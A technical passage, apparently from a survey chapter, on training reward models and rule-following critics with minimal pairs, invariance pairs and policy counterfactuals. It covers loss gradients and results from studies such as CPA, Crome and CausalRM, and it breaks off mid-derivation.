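If the critic recognised edited text as accurately as BERT recognised the revised film reviews (77.3%), it would be right 77% of the time if every edit inserted a violation, 64% if three-quarters did, and 50% if half did. The 50% figure holds only if insertions and repairs leave the same traces. If the traces differ, the second check would miss the problem because it treats all edited text alike, but the first could still find it.

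A score near 50% on either check rules out only the cues the classifier could learn. A word-count model can't detect a habit of sentence structure, for example, so the classifier should be about as capable as the critic. Testing the critic on violations from a different generator can expose habits that both classifiers missed.

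## Training a critic on pairs

Whether a critic is trained on two labelled outputs or on a single comparison between them matters more for minimal pairs than for ordinary data. Training on a comparison doesn't teach the critic to rely on anything the two outputs share, but it also can't correct a mistake the critic has already learned about those shared parts.

### Two losses for the same pair

A loss measures how wrong a model's answer is, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. Suppose a critic gives each output a score r, with higher scores for compliance. The sigmoid function, σ(r) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʳ), turns the score into a probability that the output complies, so a score of 0 means 50%. Let r⁺ be the score of the corrected output and r⁻ that of the rejected one. Pointwise training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for both members of a pair is:

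pointwise loss = −log σ(r⁺) − log(1 − σ(r⁻))

The loss is small only if the critic considers the corrected output likely to comply and the rejected output unlikely to.

Pairwise training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for contests between two items. In the derivation given by *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each item has a strength p, and item i beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as eʳ turns this probability into σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), which gives:

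pairwise loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that only the gap between the two scores affects this loss. Scoring the corrected output 1 and the rejected output −2 gives the same loss as scoring them 5 and 2. But if the critic passes every output that scores above 0, it judges both outputs correctly in the first case and passes the violation in the second.

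Developers can use labelled outputs to choose a threshold after training, but a single threshold may not be enough. The critic could add 4 points to both replies in each refund pair and nothing to replies about baggage without changing the pairwise loss. With minimal pairs, the added amount can depend on anything the two replies share, such as their tone or an apology.

### What each loss does to a shared feature

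The consequences are easiest to see in a linear critic, which scores an output by a weighted sum of its features, r = w·h + b. Here h lists the features, w their weights, and b is a constant. The gradient of a loss gives the direction in which it rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. For the weights w, the two gradients are:

pairwise: −(1 − σ(r⁺ − r⁻)) · (h⁺ − h⁻)

pointwise: −(1 − σ(r⁺)) · h⁺ + σ(r⁻) · h⁻

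The pairwise gradient is proportional to the difference between the two outputs' features. If a feature has the same value s in both outputs, its gradients are:

pairwise: 0

pointwise: s · (σ(r⁺) + σ(r⁻) − 1)

The pairwise loss therefore does not change the weight of a shared feature, whereas the pointwise loss does unless the two probabilities of compliance sum to one.

Suppose earlier training on safety data has made the critic favour apologies, and it is now given a refund pair in which both replies apologise. The apology feature is 1 in both replies and has a weight of 2. The feature for the edited phrase is 1 when the phrase denies the refund and −1 when it grants it, and has a weight of 1.5. With b at 0, the corrected reply scores 3.5 and the rejected reply 0.5. The critic assigns a 95% probability that the corrected reply is better, but it also assigns a 62% probability that the rejected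 reply complies, and so passes it. The table shows how each loss would change the weights in one step with a learning rate of 1.

| Loss | Edited phrase | Apology | Constant b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | +0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Pointwise | +0.65 | −0.59 | −0.59 |

The pairwise loss provides little further correction because the critic already ranks the pair correctly. If training continues until the phrase's weight exceeds 2, the critic will give the right verdict on both replies, but the apology will still add 2 points. Those points could lead the critic to accept a reply whose violation it recognises less clearly.

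The pointwise loss reduces both the apology's weight and b, because from this pair alone, either the apology or general leniency could have raised both scores. Pairs without an apology push b back up when it falls too low. Removing a shortcut therefore requires pairs with the incidental feature and pairs without it.

If the apology's weight starts at zero, minimal pairs won't raise it under the pairwise loss. But if they are mixed with ordinary preference pairs in which the better reply apologises more often, the critic learns from the ordinary pairs to use the apology as a shortcut. The minimal pairs counter this only indirectly, by increasing the weight on the edited phrase, which leaves fewer errors that weight on the apology could reduce. Under both losses, the critic still puts weight on whatever differs, including words such as "not".

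With the pointwise loss, it may also matter when the critic sees each reply in a pair. If the two replies fall in different training steps, the first changes the apology's weight and the second has to change it back. Qiu and colleagues tested this by training four small models on human-edited reviews and inference pairs, either shuffled or with each text in the same batch as its edit. Keeping each pair together raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by less than one point, while T5 lost a point on inference. The largest gain was 2.1 points, for RoBERTa on inference, and about four-fifths of it came from a single test of negation.

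### Why the cancellation is inexact in a neural network

In a neural critic, h is the network's representation of the whole text, which training also changes. Most language models compute the representation of each word from that word and the ones before it. A greeting before the edit therefore has the same representation in both replies, but the representations of words after the edit can differ. The critic usually computes its score from the representation at the end of the text, and the edit can affect how much an earlier apology contributes to that representation. When it does, the apology receives some gradient even though its words are identical in both replies.

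The network also processes the apology and the edited phrase with the same weights, so an update meant for one can affect the other. Pairwise training may therefore strengthen or weaken a shortcut based on shared text, but the loss does not consistently push that shortcut towards zero.

How a critic computes its score affects how far training on one pair generalizes. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model trained on the same data with the same pairwise loss. An explicit reward model computes a score from the final representation, as above. An implicit one uses the probability that the model assigns to the reply's words, relative to the probability before training. When training raises an implicit model's score for one reply, the score for a paraphrase may stay the same or even fall.

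Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from six language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models were usually better at ranking paraphrased and translated replies, while the implicit ones did as well or better on mathematics and code. This favours the explicit kind for a critic, because a critic trained on "does not qualify" should also accept "isn't eligible". They found similar results for models that judge a reply by the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether it is good.

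Minimal pairs have a further disadvantage under the pairwise loss, which Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe in *When Distance Distracts*. For the final layer, which turns the representation into a score, the size of the update is:

(1 − σ(r⁺ − r⁻)) × distance between h⁺ and h⁻

The first factor measures the critic's error. Because of the second, two nearly identical texts produce a weak update even if the critic ranks them wrongly. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper limit on the update, assuming that changes in the weights affect texts with similar representations in similar ways. In their measurements, updates grew with distance among pairs with the same error, which supports the limit.

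In RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark for reward models, the reasoning pairs were closest together and produced the weakest updates. They include pairs of programs that differ by little more than one mistake. Safety pairs, such as a refusal and a harmful answer, were much further apart. If a builder mixes the two kinds, the crude contrasts will influence the critic more than the subtle ones.

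Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its members, relative to a running average. Across two small models and two training sets, accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 points and average accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points. Without the running average, reasoning accuracy in one setting was 65.0%, about ten points lower than with the standard loss. NormBT is also risky for edited data, because an edit that fails to change the correct verdict often produces a very close pair too, and the method would amplify its false label.

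### Written critiques as targets

Some critics write a critique instead of returning a score. They learn to predict each word of a target text, t, from the input and the words before it:

loss = −Σₖ log p(tₖ | rule, request, reply, t₁ … tₖ₋₁)

For the rejected refund reply, the target could be: "Violation. 'Qualifies for a refund' breaks the 30-day rule, because the customer bought the ticket 40 days ago." A word-by-word comparison with the corrected reply gives the location of the violation, and the builder's record gives the rule. A language model that sees both replies and the purchase date can then write the explanation. An off-target change does more harm here than with a simple verdict. If the editor also rewrote the greeting, the comparison will mark the greeting as part of the violation.

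The critic's own input should contain only one of the replies, since that is all it will have in use. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, follow this principle in SCRIT, a method for training critics of mathematical and scientific solutions. During data generation, the model sees a student's solution and a correct reference solution to the same problem. It works in four stages:

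1. Analyse the reference for its key concepts, steps and likely pitfalls.
2. Critique the student's solution step by step, stopping at the first error.
3. State whether the solution is correct and which step contains the first error.
4. Correct the solution from that step onwards.

The model then checks the corrected solution and discards the critique if the solution still contains an error it can find. This removes critiques that approve every step and then reject the final answer because it differs from the reference. About half of the 665,000 solutions yielded a critique that passed. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 170,000 of these critiques, half of them for correct solutions, and left the reference out of the input.

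The critic produced successful corrections for 50.0% of deliberately incorrect solutions, up from 39.7%. On the model's own solutions, the rate rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. The F1 score for finding the first error, which balances performance on correct and incorrect solutions, rose from 37.8 to 45.0.

SCRIT's pairs are not minimal, because the reference is a randomly chosen correct solution, often from a different model, and may solve the problem another way. A word-by-word comparison would be useless, but the reference still helped. With critiques the model wrote without a reference, average correction accuracy levelled off at 55.1%, compared with 58.3% for SCRIT.

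Tang and colleagues also tried inserting errors into correct solutions and then having the model critique them, which is closer to minimal-pair construction. Training with this method lowered the model's accuracy from 53.0% to 49.0%. They attribute the drop to the inserted errors being simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods differ in how they produce both errors and critiques.

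Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, obtain the location of an error from a checklist. Their system, DARS, has one model grade students' answers and another critique the grading. For each answer, a language model first decides whether the student mentioned each element that the marking scheme requires, and different decisions lead to different assessments. Each assessment has a vector v with 1 for every element it credits and 0 for the rest. Subtracting the vector of an assessment with the wrong score from that of one with the right score gives:

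Δ = v(right score) − v(wrong score)

If the wrong assessment credits the third of four elements, the right one doesn't, and they agree on the rest, then Δ = (0, 0, −1, 0). A program turns the −1 into a hint that the grader credited something the student hadn't written, and GPT-4 Turbo expands the hint into a critique. In one example, the grader gave three points for an answer on protein synthesis, partly for explaining that the process ends at a stop codon. The trained critic objected that the student hadn't mentioned this, and the grader lowered the score to two.

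Critiques from the trained 3-billion-parameter critic raised grading accuracy from 69.3% to 72.5%, while critiques from GPT-4 lowered it to 61.4%. A classifier that returned only a score reached 75.2%, so using written critiques meant giving up some accuracy. In a human check, the trained critic identified the error accurately in only 64% of cases. Some of the training critiques may have been wrong, because the method assumes that an assessment with the right score also credited the right elements. An assessor who wrongly credits one element and overlooks another can still reach the right total.

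A checklist of this kind would suit a critic that enforces several rules. The two outputs in a minimal pair should then differ in exactly one entry, and a difference in any other entry would mean that the edit had introduced or fixed a violation of a second rule.

Good explanations in the training data don't guarantee good verdicts. The verdict may be one word in fifty, so most of the loss comes from the explanation's wording. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Mirror-Verifier, a critic of mathematical solutions. A small model, which was shown the true solution and told not to mention it, wrote each training critique, and a filter kept the critiques with the right verdict. The trained critic then weighted the votes among 16 attempts at each problem.

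For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, imitating the critiques gave 55.5% accuracy, no better than the 55.7% from an unweighted vote. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts raised this to 58.2%. The data for reinforcement learning had to be balanced, because when most solutions were wrong, the critic learned to reject every solution.

### Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation

Zangooei and colleagues combine both kinds of training in Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation (CPA). They start with individually labelled replies and use a comparison to show what separates a violating reply from a compliant one. The finished critic judges one reply at a time.

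For each labelled reply, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a second reply to the same request, meant to have the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then decides which of the two satisfies the criterion. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, because models sometimes favour whichever reply comes first. CPA accepts the pair only if both decisions match the original label. Otherwise DeepSeek-V3.2 tries again, up to a fixed limit. The example counts imply that about 91% of the original replies got an accepted pair.

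The audit compares the replies but never judges the new one alone, so it can accept a pair that contains no violation. Suppose the original complies and the new reply, intended as a violation, also complies but less clearly. An auditor that has to choose one will pick the original in both orders, and CPA will accept the pair.

Each accepted pair appears in the training data twice, once in each order. Each original reply also appears twice, with two different explanations that lead to the correct verdict. Qwen3-8B, the model being trained, writes these explanations where it can, and DeepSeek-R1 writes the rest. The new replies appear only in comparisons, never as individual labelled examples.

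In CPA, the model reads both replies in one prompt, writes an explanation and names the reply that satisfies the criterion. CPA doesn't use the Bradley-Terry loss, but anything the two replies share still can't help the model choose.

Zangooei and colleagues trained a separate version of Qwen3-8B for each of six criteria. For the merged version, they trained one model on single replies and another on comparisons, then averaged their weights. They tried three mixes and report the best for each criterion. The scores below are macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts.

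| Criterion | Untrained | Pointwise only | Pairwise only | Merged | CPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as human-written | 64.0 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| No criminal content | 67.5 | 89.4 | 68.3 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| No harmful content | 76.4 | 88.6 | 79.7 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| No hallucination | 88.7 | 94.9 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 99.6 |
| Faithful tool parameters | 71.6 | 88.8 | 70.4 | 86.6 | 89.9 |
| Correct answer | 78.5 | 94.5 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
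| Average | 74.5 | 87.9 | 75.9 | 86.6 | 90.4 |

CPA scored highest on every criterion. Pairwise training alone was barely better than no training, which fits the earlier point that learning to rank replies doesn't teach a critic which ones are acceptable. The critic trained only on pairs may also have scored lower because the single-reply format was unfamiliar.

CPA also scored 11.8 points higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of three larger models that judged the same replies without training on the criteria. But ordinary pointwise training beat Gemini by 9.3 points, so most of CPA's lead comes from training on the labels.

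### The curvature argument

Zangooei and colleagues explain the results by the curvature of the two losses, meaning how sharply each rises as the model's weights move away from their best values. Their analysis approximates both losses as quadratic. Let w be the pointwise share of the training data, and consider one direction in which the weights can move. If the pointwise loss has curvature A and its minimum at θ₁, and the pairwise loss has curvature B and its minimum at θ₂, the two training methods arrive at:

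joint training: (w·A·θ₁ + (1 − w)·B·θ₂) / (w·A + (1 − w)·B)

merging: λ·θ₁ + (1 − λ)·θ₂

With θ₁ at 0, θ₂ at 1 and equal shares for both losses, joint training settles at 0.1 where the pointwise loss is nine times as sharply curved as the pairwise loss, and at 0.9 where the reverse is true. An equal merge gives 0.5 in both cases. Joint training can favor the loss with stronger evidence in each direction, while merging moves the same fraction of the way in every direction.

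According to Zangooei and colleagues, a pairwise loss is useful if it meets two conditions. It should be close to its minimum at the best weights for pointwise judging, so that it doesn't pull the critic away from them, and it should curve sharply in the directions that encode the criterion. They argue that using the same requests for both tasks meets the first condition, and that changing only what decides the verdict meets the second.

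If the first condition holds exactly, the formula implies that joint training reaches the pointwise minimum, whatever the curvatures. With unlimited data, adding the pairs would change nothing. The gain over pointwise training must therefore arise because the data is limited, and the pairs help determine weights that a few hundred labelled replies leave uncertain. That is plausible here, since each criterion had only about 400 to 700 labelled replies for training.

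The argument also implies that CPA leaves some shortcuts in place. The two replies in a pair are supposed to share length, style and topic, so the pairwise loss should barely depend on the critic's weights for those features. The pointwise loss alone then sets those weights. If apologetic replies usually comply in the original data, the critic will still learn to favour apologies. The gradient for shared features shows that adding each new reply as its own labelled example could counter this, but that would require auditing each reply's individual label. Such a shortcut can't show up in the reported scores, because the test and training replies come from the same datasets.

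### Other explanations for the gain

CPA outperforms pointwise training by an average of 2.5 points, but several differences besides minimal editing could explain the gap. CPA used 13,156 training examples across the six criteria, while pointwise training used 6,872. Both ran through their data four times, so CPA also involved nearly twice as many updates. A pointwise run with more explanations per reply, or more passes through the data, would help separate the effect of the pairs from that of extra training.

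Zangooei and colleagues trained each version only once per criterion. They ran each model ten times on the test set and report the variation, but this doesn't show how much the scores would change if they repeated the training with a different random seed. A gain of about one point, as for harmful content and tool parameters, could easily be due to the seed. Gains of 3 to 5 points are harder to explain that way, as is the consistent direction across all six criteria.

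The gain on correct answers may also come from overlap between the training and test data. The data for this result comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract common misconceptions, and each question supplies one correct and one incorrect answer. Zangooei and colleagues split the data by answer rather than by question, so one answer to a question can be in the training data and the other in the test data. If the correct answer is in the training data, DeepSeek-V3.2 may write the same misconception that appears in the test. They excluded the test answers from the pairs, but not close paraphrases.

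Most importantly for minimal pairs, no experiment separates the effect of small edits from the effect of having two answers to the same request. Pairing a reply with an unrestricted second reply would also hold the request fixed, and might work just as well. To test this, Zangooei and colleagues would need to train on equal numbers of minimal and unrestricted pairs. They also don't report how similar the replies in their accepted pairs are.

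Their printed example, the pickpocketing pair, suggests that at least some pairs differ in more than the violation. By the gradient argument, a critic can also give weight to the pair's differences in length and tone, and a refusal is easier to recognise than harmful advice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly warns that reward models may learn crude preferences for refusals or formatting if every rejected reply is obviously bad.

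The example belongs to the harmful-content criterion, where CPA's gain was smallest. We would expect this if the pairs there mostly taught the critic to recognise refusals, which it could already learn from the ordinary labelled replies. One printed pair and a one-point difference are too little evidence to confirm this explanation.

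## Pairs whose verdict must stay the same

A minimal pair shows a critic a change that matters, but not which changes to ignore. An invariance pair consists of two outputs that differ only in incidental features and must receive the same verdict. For example, the chatbot might tell the customer with the 40-day-old ticket, "Thanks for getting in touch. Your ticket qualifies for a refund," or give the same answer curtly, without the thanks. Both answers break the 30-day rule, so the critic has to reject both.

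### Why correct rankings are not enough

A hypothetical critic gives a reply 1 point for denying the refund, subtracts 1 point for granting it, and adds 2 points for politeness. It passes any reply that scores above 0.

| | Denies the refund (complies) | Grants the refund (violates) |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 3 | 1 |
| Curt | 1 | −1 |

Each row is a minimal pair, and the critic ranks both correctly. It still passes the polite violation, which scores as high as the curt reply that follows the rule. More minimal pairs won't remove the bonus for politeness under the pairwise loss, because that loss has no gradient on a feature both replies share. The missing comparison runs down a column. For two replies that deserve the same verdict, a suitable loss is:

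tie loss = −½ [log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₁)]

This loss is smallest when the two scores are equal. The scores of the two violating replies differ by 2, so one training step with a learning rate of 1 lowers the weight on politeness by σ(2) − ½, or about 0.38. The weight on the refund phrase doesn't change, because both replies contain the phrase.

Ties alone can't train a critic, since a critic that gives every reply the same score satisfies all of them. Pointwise training doesn't need a special loss. Each of the four replies gets its own label, and together they form two minimal pairs and two invariance pairs. The data is hard to get because a chatbot's logs rarely contain the same answer in two tones.

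*Style Over Substance (2026)* found that adding one decorative sentence, with no change in content, changed 8 to 20% of safety verdicts on particular judges, including a deployed guard model. It recommends that anyone who publishes a safety score also report how much the score changes when the replies are restyled.

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, tests sensitivity and invariance together. As *AdaJudge (2026)* describes it, each prompt has three correct and three incorrect answers, one of each in a concise style, a detailed plain style and a detailed formatted style. Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. In three the styles match, in three the correct answer is plainer, and in three it is more elaborate. A model that always preferred the more elaborate answer would score 100% when the correct answer was more elaborate and 0% when it was plainer.

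### Crome: edits that matter and ties that don't

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train reward models on both kinds of pair. Their method, Crome, starts from about 60,000 ordinary preference pairs. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists five attributes that should determine an answer's quality. For example, when a user asks for a table with two potential causes of global warming, the attributes and their weights are accuracy (0.30), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.20), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.10).

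Gemini then edits one attribute at a time, worsening the better answer and improving the worse one. Each edited answer forms a preference pair with its original. For instance, Gemini makes the weaker global warming answer more accurate by explaining how greenhouse gases trap heat.

An edit like that usually makes the answer longer too, so the pair could teach the reward model to score longer answers higher. Crome counters this by reusing the same two answers with an unrelated question and labelling them a tie. In one example, the answers discuss the themes of *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century play, and the replacement question is how a programmer should treat RS232 and RS485, two serial connection standards. Neither answer addresses that question, so a reward model that still scores one higher must be responding to something other than relevance. This method doesn't require anyone to list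 the incidental features in advance or rewrite the answers to vary them.

Srivastava and colleagues filter the new pairs with a reward model trained only on the original data. They drop a preference pair if that model already gives the right answer a probability of 80% or more, and a tie if it puts the probability between 30 and 70%. The final dataset is about 3.5 times the size of the original. This filter, like CompliBench's, favours hard pairs but also tends to keep failed edits.

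With this device, a neural network can still learn to treat all off-topic answers alike and reward length in on-topic ones. Srivastava and colleagues themselves describe the lesson for bullet points as rewarding them only when the content is relevant. Applying the device to rules also takes some care, because "Your ticket qualifies for a refund" is still false for a 40-day-old ticket when the customer has asked about baggage. Replacing the rule would be safer, since the reply that grants the refund and the one that denies it both comply with a rule about baggage fees.

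### What the two kinds of pair contribute

The main comparison uses Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model, as the base. RRM is an earlier method that also adds answers from other questions but doesn't edit individual attributes. reWordBench alters RewardBench examples in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as adding typos, paraphrasing, or writing "# bad" after every line of the correct program. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt reWordBench from its published description. The table shows the percentage accuracy of reward models that read both answers together.

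| Reward model | Held-out original data | RewardBench | RewardBench safety | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6 | 81.2 | 77.5 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 74.7 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 72.7 |

Crome did slightly worse on held-out data from the original source, as expected if the held-out pairs contain the same shortcuts as the training pairs. On reWordBench it led RRM by 8.0 points, but it already led by 5.3 points on the unaltered examples, so less than 3 points of the lead can come from better resistance to the alterations.

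The gains were less consistent on Chat-Hard, the part of RewardBench with subtle comparisons and distracting features. Crome beat RRM there by 1.3 points in the setting above, but trailed by 3.3 points when the Gemma model scored each answer separately and by 3.1 points when Qwen2.5-7B read both answers. Crome's lead over RRM on reWordBench also shrank to 3.2 points when a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, chose the attributes and wrote the edits.

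To separate the effects of the two kinds of pair, Srivastava and colleagues compared a version trained on attribute edits alone with versions that added different kinds of ties. Every version with ties did better on average. Ties made with unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its own style, much like the polite and curt refund replies. Such rewrites are harder to get right, and they found that the content of the two answers often didn't match exactly. They don't report a version with ties alone, so the experiment shows that adding ties to edits helps but doesn't test whether adding edits to ties does.

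Their theoretical analysis also shows why the ties are needed. It assumes perfect edits that change one decisive attribute and leave every incidental feature alone, and it proves that a regression can then recover the true weights with an error that grows only logarithmically with the number of incidental features. Because an incidental feature never differs within a pair, the data alone can't determine its weight. The regression sets that weight to zero because it selects the smallest weights that fit. Nothing comparable removes a preference for politeness that a reward model has already learned. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also note that the "causal" attributes are only those that the language model labels as relevant.

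### Penalising a feature instead of ignoring it

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people judge each RATE-edited pair, with 100 pairs for each of the five features. The researchers then calculated skew, which is how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, which is how often its choice conflicts with the human majority.

A model can favor a feature as often as people do and still disagree with them about individual answers. Four reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, yet their choices conflicted with the human majority in 40.6% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted in more than 50% of pairs. Three general-purpose models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the flattering version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about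 half the time.

The preferences in the reward models' training data were weaker. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the answer with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one had jargon. On the edited pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the reward models' choices was +0.36, compared with −0.12 for people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that training amplified small imbalances in the data.

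Instead of using ties, they took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the chosen answer as the winner. For the refund rule, this would mean comparing a curt correct reply with a polite wrong one. Such a pair counters a preference for politeness, but politeness appears only in the losing reply. In the linear example, the tie loss stops changing the weight on politeness once that weight reaches zero, but the new pair's loss would still lower it by 0.12 in the next step, so the critic would start to penalise politeness.

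Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the four reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, sometimes with a few hundred ordinary examples. The table gives the average changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for miscalibration.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
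| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than the sampling error. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for flattery and lists to overcorrection, but the increases could also be noise. Before the fine-tuning, the reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, so there was no excess preference to remove. A tie would also have been the wrong label for the list pairs, because people preferred the list.

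Training on pairs for one feature at a time barely changed average RewardBench scores. When Bharadwaj and colleagues combined the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, the scores fell by about 0.9%. The combined training reduced the preference for longer answers from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human rate of 33.7%. It also reduced the preference for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%.

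### Separating the information inside the model

Both methods depend on edited text. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, change the model instead. Their CausalRM takes the representation h that a language model computes for a request and an answer, and splits it into two shorter lists of numbers:

h → z_c (128 numbers, meant for what decides the reward)

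h → z_n (512 numbers, meant for everything else)

The reward depends only on z_c. A second predictor is trained to predict the preferred answer from z_n, while the rest of the model is trained to make that predictor fail, which should remove information useful for the prediction from z_n. A decoder has to rebuild h from both parts, so the model can't discard information it doesn't need. Further penalties limit how much information each part carries.

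This objective does not identify which features are incidental. If apologies predict the label in the training data, removing predictive information from z_n favors encoding apologies in z_c, where they can affect the reward. Yang and colleagues prove that the decisive part can be recovered in principle. Their proof assumes data from several environments in which the incidental features vary enough to be identified, and a representation that stays stable across those environments. They list controlled changes across environments as future work.

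The method nevertheless resisted a shortcut that the researchers planted. In a dialogue dataset, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. At test time, they added it to both at the same rate. The drop below is relative to the same method trained and tested on clean data.

| Reward model | Accuracy with the planted phrase | Drop |
|---|---|---|
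| Standard | 59.2% | 11.4 |
| InfoRM (limits information but doesn't split it) | 66.8% | 4.0 |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | 1.7 |

Without the opposing predictor, CausalRM's accuracy on this test was 67.3%, so the predictor helps. The reason is less clear, given that the phrase predicted the label. Two methods that require specifying which feature to suppress scored 66.7% and 67.1%.

Yang and colleagues also report that CausalRM's average reward hardly varies with the length of correct mathematical solutions. The standard deviation across length groups was 0.03, compared with 0.09 and 0.12 for the two methods that specifically target length. This is weaker evidence than the planted-phrase result because, unlike RATE, it doesn't compare edited versions of the same solution.

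Yang and colleagues also used minimal pairs to test sensitivity. They changed only the final answer in mathematical solutions, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, using 100 cases of each kind from each of seven datasets. When the answer became wrong, CausalRM lowered its reward 86.1% of the time, the standard model 65.0% and InfoRM 29.1%. InfoRM had been less affected by the planted phrase than the standard model, yet it lowered its reward for far fewer of the wrong answers. The two tests used separately trained models for dialogue and mathematics, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a reward model can become less responsive to both incidental and decisive features.

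CausalRM took only slightly longer to train than the standard model (6.5 hours compared with 6.2), whereas Crome initially generates about ten edited answers for every original pair. Yang and colleagues didn't compare CausalRM with Crome, and the two use different base models and mostly different tests. CausalRM's ordinary accuracy was 1.7 to 2.6 points higher than the standard model's across mathematics and dialogue.

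### A feature can be incidental under one rule and decisive under another

Invariance pairs can teach a critic to ignore a feature only if that feature varies within the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues' method covers the five features they chose. Crome's unrelated questions cover more, because they can use any difference between two existing answers, but they still miss features that never differ within a pair. For example, if every reply in the refund data is in English, no tie teaches the critic to judge a Spanish reply as it would an English one.

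Deciding which features the critic should ignore is harder. Suppose the ticket seller adds a rule that every reply must thank the customer. The polite and curt refund replies still deserve the same verdict under the 30-day rule, but only the curt one violates the courtesy rule. A critic that has learned to ignore tone can't enforce the courtesy rule. CausalRM makes one split for all its training data, so it would have to keep tone in the part that sets the reward, where tone could again affect refund verdicts. Crome chooses its attributes for each question, and format counts as decisive in the global warming example because the user asked for a table. Conciseness is on the same list although the user didn't ask for a short answer, so some of Crome's edits train the reward model to use length in its scores.

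*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance (2026)* measured the harm from too much invariance in chat models that receive demographic information. On questions where people should receive equal treatment, accuracy fell during ordinary reinforcement learning but held steady under one of the invariance objectives. On questions that call for different treatment, accuracy stayed lower under that objective than under ordinary reinforcement learning.

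A judge can also decide case by case which differences matter. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to list the differences between two answers and mark each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial "unless specifically requested by the prompt". The model turns the material differences into criteria, applies them to both answers and picks a winner. During reinforcement learning, it earns a reward only if it picks the right winner. The reward grows with how well its stated differences and criteria match a verified list, so a correct choice with a poor justification doesn't earn the full reward.

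The 8-billion-parameter version scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, and the next best model in the comparison scored 74.4%. On RewardBench, which doesn't vary style systematically, it scored 86.1%, behind ArmoRM, an older reward model that returns only a score, at 90.4%. RightDiff can't serve as a pointwise critic because it has to compare two answers.

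## Whether the critic uses the rule

Tone matters under a courtesy rule but not under a refund rule, so a critic that enforces several rules has to read the one it is given. Minimal pairs do little to teach this. Both replies in the refund pair come with the same 30-day limit, so the limit doesn't distinguish the one that fails from the one that passes, and a critic can do just as well on the pair without reading the rule.

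A critic may even memorise a rule instead of reading it. Suppose the thousand refund pairs cover tickets of every age, so that searching for "not" no longer works. The critic has to compare each ticket's age with 30 days, but the limit is 30 in every example, so it can memorise the number. Its verdicts will then be correct until the seller extends the limit to 60 days, after which it will wrongly flag refunds for 40-day-old tickets. Adding a baggage rule and a courtesy rule to the data doesn't solve this, because the critic can recognise the topic and apply the rule it has memorised for that topic. The data has to include the same reply under rules that give opposite verdicts, so that the critic can't judge it without reading the rule.

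### Crossing the rule with the reply

A policy counterfactual keeps the output fixed and changes the rule so that the correct verdict changes. For the customer with the 40-day-old ticket, changing the limit to 60 days makes it right to grant the refund and wrong to deny it.

| | Reply grants the refund | Reply denies the refund |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day limit | Violates | Complies |
| 60-day limit | Complies | Violates |

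Each row is a minimal pair, and each column is a policy counterfactual. Every rule and every reply appears once with each verdict, so a critic that uses only the rule or only the reply scores 50%.

Reading both is not enough if the critic scores them separately and adds the results. For any such critic:

r(30, denies) + r(60, grants) = r(30, grants) + r(60, denies)

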